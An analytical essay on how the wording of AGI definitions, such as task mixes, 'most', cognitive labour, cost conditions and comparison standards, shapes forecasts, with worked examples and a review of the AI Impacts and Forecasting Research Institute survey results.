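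Some of the value judgements are easy to see. A definition based on paid work treats unpaid work as less important, and one that excludes physical tasks ranks mental ability above physical ability. A less obvious example is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". They implied, without explaining why, that what the models did badly, including arithmetic and sticking to facts, was less important.

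Another choice is whether to compare machines with individuals or groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the combined intellectual ability of all humanity in his comparison, while most tests measure one system working alone. A commenter on the linkpost to Toner's essay shows how much this matters by asking when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, although humans arguably had the brains for it in the Stone Age and lacked the right surroundings. Even today, nobody could do it alone in a room with a notepad.

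Definitions also differ on whether intelligence includes choosing good goals. Legg and Hutter's formula measures success at whatever goal the environment sets, so a machine that excelled at filling the world with paperclips could score very highly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a definition could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worthwhile. A machine with that ability might refuse some instructions, and people disagree about whether they want one that does.

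Adopting a shared scale purely for convenience may not avoid these problems. Morris and colleagues presented their 2023 levels of AGI as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for one of those purposes may not be the best for another. For example, a scale for assessing risk will look different depending on whether its designers worry more about human extinction or about harms that AI already causes.

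Even so, people don't have to stop defining AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* does not treat value judgements as a flaw. It recommends making them explicit, which a forecaster can do. In a 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further, but they object to AGI as the overarching goal of AI research. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

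That paper also considers the reply that better definitions would be enough. It concedes that the 2023 levels help expose hidden disagreements, and that a better account of AGI may be possible. But it argues that AGI appeals to people largely because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also argues that the word has acquired a cultural significance that encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

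Like their criticism of OpenAI's charter, these are objections to a goal and count for less against a forecast. Choosing what to forecast always involves values, including for Toner's milestones, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on those values. A town may measure the height of its river because it cares about floods, but people who care about different things can still read the same number off the gauge.

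The difficulty returns when the condition requires a value judgement, as the tracker definition does by requiring work of "better quality". People can agree on what makes an invoice better, but they may disagree about a therapy session or a history lesson even after seeing exactly what the machine did. Stating the choice openly is enough only if the statement includes who judges quality and by what standard, and if readers see it. A headline that gives only "AGI by 2030" omits that information.

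### General over which mix of tasks?

Majumdar's argument in *The Relativity of AGI* starts from the premise that AGI is not a property of a system by itself. He defines it relative to a set of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ that says how much each task counts, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He then gives nine requirements, including adapting to a task, benefiting from earlier tasks and coping with small changes. The requirement most like a survey definition is breadth:

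$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \geq \theta\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is the score of system $A$ on task $\tau$ with budget $B$. The system must have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of reaching the pass mark $\theta$ on a task drawn at random from the mix $\mu$. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must pass at least 90% of the tasks, weighted by their share of the mix.

Suppose a system passes every writing task and fails every bookkeeping task. It meets the 90% requirement if the mix is 95% writing and 5% bookkeeping, but the same system falls short if the mix is 80% writing and 20% bookkeeping. Majumdar proves the general point by putting all the weight first on a task that the system does well and then on one that it does badly. The proof is simple and, given his premises, correct.

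He also argues that appealing to a general ability to learn still requires choosing a mix of tasks. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible pattern is equally likely. In a world where 2, 4, 6, 8 is as likely to continue with 58 as with 10, a learner who guesses 10 has no advantage. Our world is more orderly, so some learners do better in it. But judging learners by how well they do in our world already favours some tasks over others, as Legg and Hutter did when they gave simple environments more weight.

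Some of Majumdar's conclusions go beyond his proofs. He says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but his theorem only covers changes larger than $\delta$, the share of failures that the definition permits. If the definition permits 10%, an arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a system already at that limit. A system that fails 4% of tasks would fall short on breadth only if the mix shifted by more than 6 percentage points.

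He also concludes that there is no AGI independent of the mix. For a finite list of tasks $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$, he shows that a system's lowest average score under any mix is its score on its worst task:

$$\min_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\big] = \min_{j}\, \Pi(\tau_j, A; B).$$

A system that passes every task on the list passes under every mix of tasks. A definition that says "all" therefore needs only a list of tasks, while one that says "most" also needs weights. Majumdar sets aside definitions that say "all" because adding one impossible task would defeat any system, but this is less of a problem if the list contains only tasks that people can do. His framework also permits claims about a stated range of mixes, such as every mix in which no occupation counts for more than 5%.

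He also shows that no computer program can correctly decide for every system, given its description, whether it is AGI. He infers that an AI couldn't reliably certify itself or its successors in this way. An examiner can still test a particular system by running it on a finite list of tasks, each with a time limit, and counting the passes.

Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors". That is a fair criticism of a forecast of "AGI by 2035" with no further explanation. It doesn't apply to a forecast with a definite meaning, even if that forecast turns out to be badly wrong. An example is a forecast that, by 2035, machines will be able to do 90% of the tasks in a named database, weighted by the hours people spent on them in 2019.

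Melanie Mitchell has a related objection to the word "general". In Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said that humans don't really have general intelligence either, only specific kinds suited to their environments. A definition can allow for this by comparing machines with people only on things that people do.

She also predicted that people would try to "redefine it into existence" by the end of 2025. Majumdar's result shows that this would be easy, because a company that chooses the mix of tasks after seeing how its system performs can give most of the weight to whatever the system does well. Forecasters can prevent this by fixing the tasks and weights in advance.

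## Most of which work, compared with whom, and at what cost

FutureSearch's tracker defines AGI as arriving when "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", but doesn't specify which tasks count or how to weight them. Nearly every word of the definition can be read in more than one way, and FutureSearch used three versions in one post. It asked in the title when AI would automate "all" cognitive labour, wrote "most" and "automatable" in the definition, and captioned the chart as predictions of when most cognitive labour "will be fully automated". AI might be able to do most desk work years before it can do all of it, and employers might take years more to hand it over.

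### Most

A commenter in the Hacker News thread asked whether "most" meant most of the time people spend, most tasks, most of the value or most job descriptions. These measures can give very different answers.

Imagine an economy of 100 workers, with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year each, 30 analysts who earn $80,000, and 10 specialists who earn $300,000. If AI can do the clerks' work and nothing else, it can do most of the labour when labour is measured by number of workers (60%), but not when it is measured by wages ($1.8 million of $7.2 million, or 25%) or by number of occupations (one in three).

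If AI could instead do the analysts' and specialists' work but not the clerks', it would cover 40% of workers, 75% of wages and two-thirds of occupations. This may be the more realistic case. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database on features that should make them easier or harder to automate. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, with management, science and engineering near the top. Exposure scores don't predict when work will be automated, but if that pattern holds, weighting by wages will tend to give an earlier date for AGI than counting workers.

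If AI could do 80% of the tasks in each of the 100 jobs, measured by working time, most tasks would be automatable but no occupation would be, because every job would still include something that only a person can do. Even so, employers might need far fewer people. If they wanted no more output than before and could pool the remaining tasks, 20 people could do the work of 100.

The same 80% could raise or lower the pay of the 20 who keep their jobs, depending on which tasks are left. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that when machines take over the simpler parts of an occupation, the rest demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. If machines take over the hardest parts instead, more people can do what remains, and wages tend to fall.

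Counting tasks also means deciding where one task ends and the next begins. A machine that can do 6 of a job's 10 tasks can do 60% of them. If someone splits each of the other four in two, the machine can do 6 out of 14, or 43%, although neither the machine nor the job has changed. Weighting by time or pay avoids this. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative, weights each task $T$ by what people earn while doing it:

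$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i h_{i,T}\, r_i}{\sum_i H_i\, r_i}.$$

Here $h_{i,T}$ is the hours person $i$ spends on the task, $r_i$ is their hourly pay, and $H_i$ is the total hours they work. An hour spent on email therefore counts four times as much for someone whose hourly pay is four times as high.

Davidson weights work by its pay in 2020. Some fixed year is necessary because, if the weights followed current pay, work would stop counting once machines took it over. If employers in the 100-worker economy gave all the clerical work to machines, nobody would earn anything for it, and its weight would drop to zero. AI that could do 25% of paid labour before the change could do 0% of the labour that people still got paid for afterwards. A forecaster who kept updating the weights might wait a very long time for AI to be able to do "most" paid work, even as machines took over one occupation after another.

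The tracker definition has no base year, but Nikola Jurkovic, whose forecast appears on FutureSearch's chart, includes one in a definition of his own. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* defines AGI as a system that can perform "95% of the remote labor that existed in 2022".

That definition also replaces "most" with a number, which the tracker definition doesn't. The difference between 51% and 95% matters more the longer AI takes to get from one to the other. Davidson's simulations, summarized for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve. On those figures, if one person read "most" as 51% and another as 95%, their forecast dates would probably differ by less than three years, but could differ by a decade.

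Much of the speed comes from AI helping with AI research. A simpler calculation by Davidson that left this out gave about eight years. Jurkovic expects the same feedback and so thinks definitions hardly matter, barring a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown. People who doubt the feedback have more reason to care about the percentage.

### Purely cognitive

"Purely cognitive" could describe work that involves no physical labor, or the thinking involved in any work. Jurkovic's "remote labor" is close to the first, narrower meaning. Davidson uses the broader one and counts any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a way to fix it, and deciding second by second how to move. AI would then have to be able to do the thinking in nearly every job, often in real time.

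Suppose a nurse's 40-hour week consists of 12 hours of records, handovers and planning, 8 hours of lifting and washing patients, and 20 hours of tasks that mix mental and physical work, such as judging whether a wound is infected while cleaning it. On the narrow reading, only the first 12 hours are cognitive labour. On the broad reading, the mixed tasks also count, which brings the total to at least 32 hours. A system that could do only the records, handovers and planning would have automated 100% of the nurse's cognitive labour on the narrow reading, but at most three eighths of it on the broad reading.

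Management counts as non-physical work under any test based on physical effort, since a manager can hold meetings, set budgets and review staff over video. It is near the top of Schaal's exposure ranking for related reasons. But managers also make promises, take the blame and persuade people to stay in their jobs, and it's unclear that a machine could take over these duties just by thinking better.

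Selling varies even more. Someone who sells software by phone does purely cognitive work, while someone who takes clients to dinner relies partly on being good company in person. The same doubt came up in the Hacker News thread, where one commenter suggested that AGI should be able to seduce people and another wondered whether seduction was a cognitive task at all.

If a definition leaves out physical work, forecasters don't have to predict progress in robotics as well as in software. The condition is also easier to meet, so it should be met earlier, or at least no later. But the economy could still depend heavily on people at that point.

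In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the essential work and workers' share of income approaches zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that essential physical tasks, such as handling objects, need far more computing power than essential mental ones. People can then keep doing the physical tasks for a long time, and workers keep a positive share of income while the economy grows.

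Davidson's model has a similar limit. If the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed fixed, even an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. Better technology would raise that limit over time, and AI might well speed up its development. Still, forecasting when machines could keep the world running by themselves requires something like Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, in which machines do the physical work too.

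### Labour

"Labour" most naturally means work that people do for pay. Restricting AGI to paid work ties the date of its arrival to jobs, which many people want to know about, but it leaves out a great deal of thought. If tasks are weighted by wages, deciding how to vote has no weight, and neither does a teenager's history essay. A machine may well write a better essay in seconds for less than a cent, but the essay was meant to help the teenager learn some history, so it's not obvious what automating it would mean.

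A fixed list of tasks leaves out new kinds of work. If office workers moved into jobs that didn't exist in 2022, machines could become able to do 95% of 2022's remote labour while office employment stayed fairly high. The forecast would then have come true without mass unemployment. Davidson lists the lack of a fixed set of tasks as a weakness of his own measure.

People want some work to be done by a human, even when a machine could do it better. Computers have been better than the best chess players for decades, yet people still pay to watch other people play. Whether machines have automated a chess professional's job depends on whether that job is to produce strong moves, which they have long been able to do, or to take part in a contest between people, which no machine can do. Wedding celebrants and some artists are in a similar position, and many people would insist on a human judge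 even if a machine's sentences were fairer.

The AI Impacts surveys tell respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human. FutureSearch gives no such instruction, but this matters less than it would for a definition that required machines to do "all" labour. Jobs that depend on being human, such as playing professional chess, could stop machines from doing most of the work only if they became a large part of the economy. That is possible if people spend the money they save on automated services on being served by other people.

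### Automatable

A job can be automatable for years before anyone automates it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between when a capability first exists, perhaps inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it transforms society. According to Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, most automation forecasts are about whether automation would be technically possible. FutureSearch's definition is also about technical possibility, but its chart caption describes adoption.

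Feasibility is the better choice for anyone who wants early warning, because it doesn't depend on licensing laws, union contracts or how quickly managers change their habits. Adoption is much easier to observe, though. A statistician can count the clerks that companies employ, but someone has to test a machine to find out whether it could replace them.

"Could" also needs limits, because almost any office task might be automatable if a company spent ten years reorganising itself around AI. Davidson therefore asks what AI can "readily" do, meaning that the engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and that organisations could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. An insurer whose claims rules exist mostly in its employees' heads might need six months to write them down, in which case AI could readily handle the claims. The same model would not meet this standard if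 writing down the rules took three years.

Whether AI can automate a job also depends on how many copies of it can run. Suppose an AI can do a job that 10 million people hold, but the world has only enough chips to run 100,000 copies at a human pace. Davidson would count that AI as able to perform the job but not to automate it, because it could replace only 1% of the workers. "Labor is automatable" seems the stricter condition, but a forecaster who pictures a single impressive demonstration will probably give an earlier date than one who considers how many copies are needed.

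Supervision may be the hardest part to pin down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats doing a task and checking it as having separate costs. The share of tasks that machines can take over is

$$m_A = \int_0^1 \mathbb{I}\,[c_A(i) < w]\, di,$$

where $c_A(i)$ is the cost of having an AI agent do task $i$, $w$ is the human wage, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. A second formula of the same shape gives the share of tasks whose results a human expert can check within a set budget. A task can be on the first list and not on the second.

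For example, a lawyer who charges $200 an hour might take three hours to draft a contract, for $600. An AI might draft it for $5. If the lawyer needs an hour to check the draft, the total is $205 and a third of the human labour remains. If the lawyer has to work through every clause again, checking takes three hours and the total is $605. The AI drafts the whole contract in both cases, but in the second it saves no labour.

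This question already arises in programming. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* reported in April 2026 that the head of Anthropic's coding tool said AI wrote "pretty much 100 percent" of the company's code. It also described software engineers running several agents at once. The commenter who objected to "most" considered a developer in roughly this position, "still in the driver's seat" while AI wrote most of the code, and thought AI was probably not doing most of the developer's cognitive labour. The AI Impacts surveys address this by specifying "unaided" machines and OpenAI's charter by requiring "highly autonomous" systems, but the tracker definition has no equivalent term.

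### Than humans

A machine that translates better than 60 out of 100 professional translators is better than the typical professional, well short of the best, and far better than the typical person, who speaks one or two languages. The median professional is a sensible standard for a forecast about jobs, because an employer who needs a translator next week will hire someone from the middle of the profession. Someone who cares about scientific breakthroughs may have more reason to compare machines with the best scientists, since a small number of people make many of the discoveries.

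One term that forecasters use is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* traces to Ryan Greenblatt. It means a system that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Other forecasters may have the median worker in mind, and both groups could honestly say they were predicting machines that outperform "humans".

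The comparison also depends on whether the humans can use computers. A machine could beat an unaided human long before it beat a human with a machine to help. After he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued that such a team was stronger than either alone. Today it isn't clear that the person adds anything.

The same could happen in offices. A model might write better market reports than any analyst working alone, but worse ones than an analyst who uses the model, so the company would keep the analyst. A forecaster who compares AI with people as they worked in 2022 would count those reports as automatable, while one who compares it with people using the latest tools would not do so until the analyst could no longer improve on the model's reports.

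### Better quality, speed and cost

The machine has to be better in all three ways at once, on the same tasks. If $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, and $q$, $t$ and $c$ are the quality, time and cost of the work for a machine ($M$) and a human ($H$), the tracker definition with "most" read as more than half becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{I}\,\big[q_i^M > q_i^H,\; t_i^M < t_i^H,\; c_i^M < c_i^H\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

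This is stricter than it looks. Suppose machines do better work than people on 70% of tasks, faster work on 80% and cheaper work on 75%. All three could hold together on as many as 70% of tasks, if the advantages overlap, or on as few as 25%, if they don't:

$$70 + 80 + 75 - 200 = 25.$$

Overlap isn't guaranteed, because a model that thinks for longer, or makes twenty attempts and keeps the best, usually gives better answers but costs more to run. It would be a mistake to quote the quality of the expensive setting alongside the price of the cheap one, which is easy to do when the figures come from different tests.

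Quality can be hard to rank even for routine work. Suppose a clerk makes five mistakes in every 1,000 invoices, at $20 each, and a machine makes one, which costs $2,000 because it pays a supplier 100 times the amount due. The machine makes fewer mistakes, but they cost twenty times as much in total.

Requiring better quality excludes decent cheap substitutes as well as poor ones. If a machine's summaries are 95% as good as a person's and cost 50 cents instead of $50, a lot of companies will buy them. Yet summarizing doesn't count as automatable under the tracker definition, even after every company has automated it. Adoption can therefore come before feasibility, the reverse of the order people usually assume.

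Speed probably matters least of the three, since machines that can do a task well usually do it quickly. A speed requirement would still rule out a system that needs a week to review a contract due tomorrow. Time is an awkward unit for comparing people with machines, because a hundred agents working for an hour put in far more effort than one agent working for an hour. In a July 2026 note on measuring AI ability, METR called money the more natural unit when human and agent effort are plotted on the same axis.

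### Should the price count?

Commenters in the Hacker News thread argued more about cost than about quality or speed. One called the tracker definition poor because they had never seen low cost as a requirement for AGI. They asked whether a machine that could do everything people can do, and more, would fail to be AGI because it was expensive.

Another reader replied that a system 95% as good as an average Harvard graduate would be scientifically interesting at $5 million a year but wouldn't transform the economy, because there are plenty of humans. At $50,000 a year, the reader argued, it would change everything very fast. The first reader answered that an Einstein who demanded $5 million would be a bad hire for routine programming but might still be worth the money elsewhere. A third reader pointed out that some executives already earn about that much and concluded that cost is "contingent"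 and shouldn't be part of the definition.

The post's author also replied to the critic, agreeing that a machine that cost $1 million a day to simulate one smart human would be a huge deal, but saying it would have "meaningfully different effects than a cheap one". The author took the cost condition from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario whose forecasters defined a "superhuman coder" partly by how many copies a company could afford to run. The critic accepted that this was a useful concept and objected only to calling it AGI.

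The author and the critic disagreed mainly about the label. The critic is right that price has no bearing on intelligence, since a model doesn't become smarter when electricity gets cheaper. But a forecast of when machines could take over most desk work needs some limit on price, because an employer wouldn't replace a $100,000 analyst with a machine that costs $365 million a year.

The critic's historical point is weaker. Gubrud's and Goertzel's early definitions and OpenAI's charter have no cost condition, but since 2016 the AI Impacts surveys have asked about machines that work "more cheaply" than people. *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022) quotes an earlier definition from Davidson, under which AGI could match anyone at nearly every cognitive task without costing more than a person would.

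As the remark about executives implies, the same machine can be too expensive for one job and a bargain for another. Suppose a machine can do any of the 100 workers' jobs better and faster than they can, at one yearly price. At $100,000, it costs less than a specialist but more than anyone else, and specialists are 10% of the workers but earn 42% of the wages. At $50,000, it also costs less than an analyst, which brings the total to 40% of workers and 75% of wages. It costs less than a clerk only below $30,000. So even though the machine's abilities never change, AGI arrives when its price drops below $80,000 if "most" refers to wages, or below $30,000 if it refers to workers.

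A definition can also let the machine cost more than a human. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the limit at five times the human cost. A machine that costs $400,000 a year and does the job as well as a worker who earns $100,000 would meet that limit, but would fail any test that requires it to be cheaper than humans. If its price halves every year, it will match the worker's pay in two years, so the choice of limit makes a modest difference to the date. If the price falls by 20% a year, that will take just over six years. With the looser limit, the ability counts sooner and the machine that costs $1 million a day is still excluded, but for a while after the limit is first met, most employers would lose money by switching.

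Davidson dropped cost from his main measure in 2023 because he didn't expect it to be an obstacle. He estimated that enough computing power to run a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $20,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours, and he expected the price to keep falling. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because demand for chips could push prices back up and the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run.

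Landymore's article suggests that AI bills can be large. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", and one engineer in Stockholm thought he probably spent more on AI than he earned. A fair test of the cost condition would compare prices for the same work at the same quality, which neither example does. An engineer who runs several agents may be getting several people's work for the money, and Catanzaro's team does AI research, which uses a lot of computing power anyway. But the examples show that cost is a separate condition, which forecasters can't assume machines will meet as soon as they are good enough.

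For each part of the tracker definition, the table shows what a forecaster gains and loses by accepting it, and one possible way to make it more exact.

| Condition | Gain | Loss | A more exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | A few stubborn tasks can't delay the date | The share depends on whether one counts workers, wages, tasks or occupations | 90% of tasks, weighted by pay in a stated year |
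| Purely cognitive | No need to predict robotics | People may still be essential to the economy, and mixed jobs are hard to classify | Work that someone could do remotely |
| Labour | A direct link to jobs | Unpaid thought doesn't count, and new kinds of work are hard to handle | Paid work in a stated year, except where customers want a person |
| Automatable | Early warning that doesn't depend on laws or habits | Hard to observe, and unclear about set-up and supervision | Profitable within a year, without routine human checking, and with enough copies to replace the workers |
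| Than humans | A familiar standard | The typical worker, the best expert and a worker with AI tools are very different standards | The median professional, with the tools of a stated year |
| Better quality and speed | Excludes cheap, poor substitutes | Also excludes slightly worse machines that employers would happily buy | At least as good, counting the damage from rare mistakes, and ready by the usual deadline |
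| Better cost | The date is close to when employers have a reason to switch | Excludes a brilliant but expensive machine | A stated multiple of the full cost of employing a person |

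## How much the wording changes experts' dates

A much stricter definition can make little difference to the dates people give, so researchers have to measure the effect by putting different wordings to similar people. AI Impacts has done this since 2016 by randomly assigning some respondents one question about human-level AI and others a second question about what looks like the same event. In 2023, the first group gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 2047, while the second group's date for the same probability was 2116.

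### Every task or every occupation

The first question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. Grace and colleagues told the group answering the second question to count an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". They told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption.

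The table gives the 50% dates from all four rounds. The last column is the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
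| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

AI Impacts recruited from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for its first two survey rounds. It added four more venues for the third round in 2023, but researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider recruitment probably doesn't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. The release of ChatGPT between the second and third rounds is a more likely reason.

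AI Impacts announced the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its respondents had all published at one of the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio (2026), 2,052 people replied, and the organisers then removed those they had invited by mistake. The 10% response rate is about what an analysis of 199 surveys, cited by AI Impacts, would predict for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Few people gave up partway through the 2023 questionnaire, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so dropouts can't account for much of the difference between the HLMI and FAOL groups.

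The difference is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks. A dental hygienist cleans teeth, takes X-rays, writes notes, calms nervous patients and decides what to do first. If machines could do each of these better and more cheaply, it's hard to see what would be left of the job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. If $T$ is the time at which each arrives and $F(t)$ is the probability that it has arrived by year $t$, then

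$$T_{\text{FAOL}} \le T_{\text{HLMI}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{\text{FAOL}}(t) \ge F_{\text{HLMI}}(t).$$

The answers have broken this rule in every round. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) attributes the gap essentially to changing the word "tasks" to "occupations". Connacher Murphy, who helps run the panel, replied that people can reasonably disagree about whether the two are equivalent. Perhaps a company could have a machine for each of the hygienist's tasks and still need time to combine them into something that could run a clinic. That might justify a gap of a few years, but it would hardly justify one of 69 years.

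The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because researchers now expect both events sooner. At the 50% level, FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI, and the ratio has risen slightly in each round. The ratio is similar at the 10% level. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027, four years ahead, and the FAOL group gave a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years ahead. Those dates are ten years apart, compared with decades at the 50% level.

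Answers to the two questions can even move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

The 2116 date is also less reliable than the 2047 date. It lies 93 years after the survey, but half the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed time spans, usually up to 50 years. Beyond that point, their forecasts come from the curve Grace and colleagues fitted to their answers. A different type of curve might put the date decades earlier or later, though the 10% dates would still differ.

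### Why the dates might differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio the organisers still had no clear explanation after the 2024 round. They point out two differences between the questions besides the wording of the milestones.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or an economic collapse. This should push the FAOL date later, but probably not by much. If a respondent thinks HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 without a disruption, and that a disruption has a 10% chance of preventing it, the overall chance falls only to 45%. It would fall to 25% only if they thought a disruption had a 50% chance of preventing it.

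The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents in the FAOL group first had to forecast when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable and forecast when that would happen, before they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group did no equivalent exercise.

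Suppose a researcher expects machines to be able to do nearly every job by 2045, but not to be better psychotherapists than people until 2110. Her date for every task or all occupations should be the date she expects for the hardest one. But if she is asked about "every task", she may picture a very capable general system and answer 2045. If she is first asked to name the last jobs to be automated and includes psychotherapy, she can hardly give a date before 2110 for all occupations.

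If this explanation is right, the HLMI dates are too early. The hardest occupation must contain at least one very hard task, so the researcher should have answered 2110 both times. Alternatively, the FAOL dates may be too late because respondents were thinking about particular jobs. Someone who reads "surgeon" may think of medical licences, lawsuits and patients who want a human, which don't affect whether a machine could do the work. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that the gap would make sense if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job, or expected at least one person to keep doing some useful work. The instruction to ignore adoption should have prevented this, but respondents may have followed it less closely when thinking about jobs than when thinking about tasks.

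These two explanations require opposite corrections. Researchers could test them by asking some people to name the hardest task before asking about HLMI, and asking others about FAOL without first asking about occupations. If the question order causes most of the gap, most of it should disappear.

Thinking about specific work doesn't always lead experts to give late dates. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years, including building a payment processing site from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a real one by Taylor Swift. But most of these tasks were well defined, and nobody had picked them as the last ones machines would master.

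The other result comes from a less direct way of getting a date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for $y$ years and it has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance, then at a constant rate the remaining time is

$$y \times \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

A researcher who has seen 40% of the distance covered in ten years would expect the rest to take another 15. The median answer implied 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each answer covers only one research area, and machines can't do everything until they reach human level in the slowest area. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the HLMI date is right.

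Summaries of the gap sometimes make it look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap of more than 69 years as a framing effect, but gives the HLMI condition as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom used that definition in their earlier survey. If Grace and colleagues had used it, a later date for FAOL would be unsurprising, because doing all jobs better than people is harder than doing most of them equally well.

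Another approach is to treat the two questions as imperfect measurements of one event. Tom Adamczewski pooled them this way in a reanalysis for AI Impacts (2024) and got a date of 2073. Pooling is reasonable only if the whole gap between the two questions' dates is a framing effect.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's answer format also changes the dates, even when the definition is exactly the same. Some people are asked to name the year by which HLMI will reach a given probability, and others are asked for its probability within a given time span. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

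Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers in either format. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance within 17 years, she must think it has at least a 50% chance within 20. Suppose a respondent in the other group gives 20% for 10 years, 36% for 20 years and 66% for 50 years. If his probability rises steadily between the last two points, it reaches 50% after 34 years. His 36% for 20 years is well below the minimum of 50% that her answer implies, though it doesn't look especially pessimistic on its own.

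Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. People may hesitate to give a high probability to something so drastic, whatever time span the question offers. They may also take the spans offered as a sensible range and spread their answers over it. Either way, few researchers seem to have an exact date in mind before they answer.

The format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts assigns formats independently of topics. About half of each group named years and half gave probabilities, and the published dates combine both halves. But the 17-year figure matters when comparing different surveys. Two surveys could use the same definition of AGI and question equally well-informed people, yet report dates more than a decade apart if their question formats differed.

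Changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, in the same two formats, so any bias from the wording or format should be similar in 2023 and 2024. The move from 2047 to 2042 is probably a real change of opinion, even if both dates are off by many years in the same direction.

The format can matter far more when probabilities are very small. Bouchard cites a survey on human extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference, when the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Murphy considers this a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than an ordinary framing effect. Forecasts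 of AGI mostly deal with probabilities in the middle of the range, where there is less room for such a large difference.

### A panel that decides whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys many of the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the US public and to "superforecasters", people who forecast very accurately in earlier tournaments.

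In the eighth wave of its survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI using one of the most detailed definitions in any survey. AGI had to be an AI system that customers could buy. It had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

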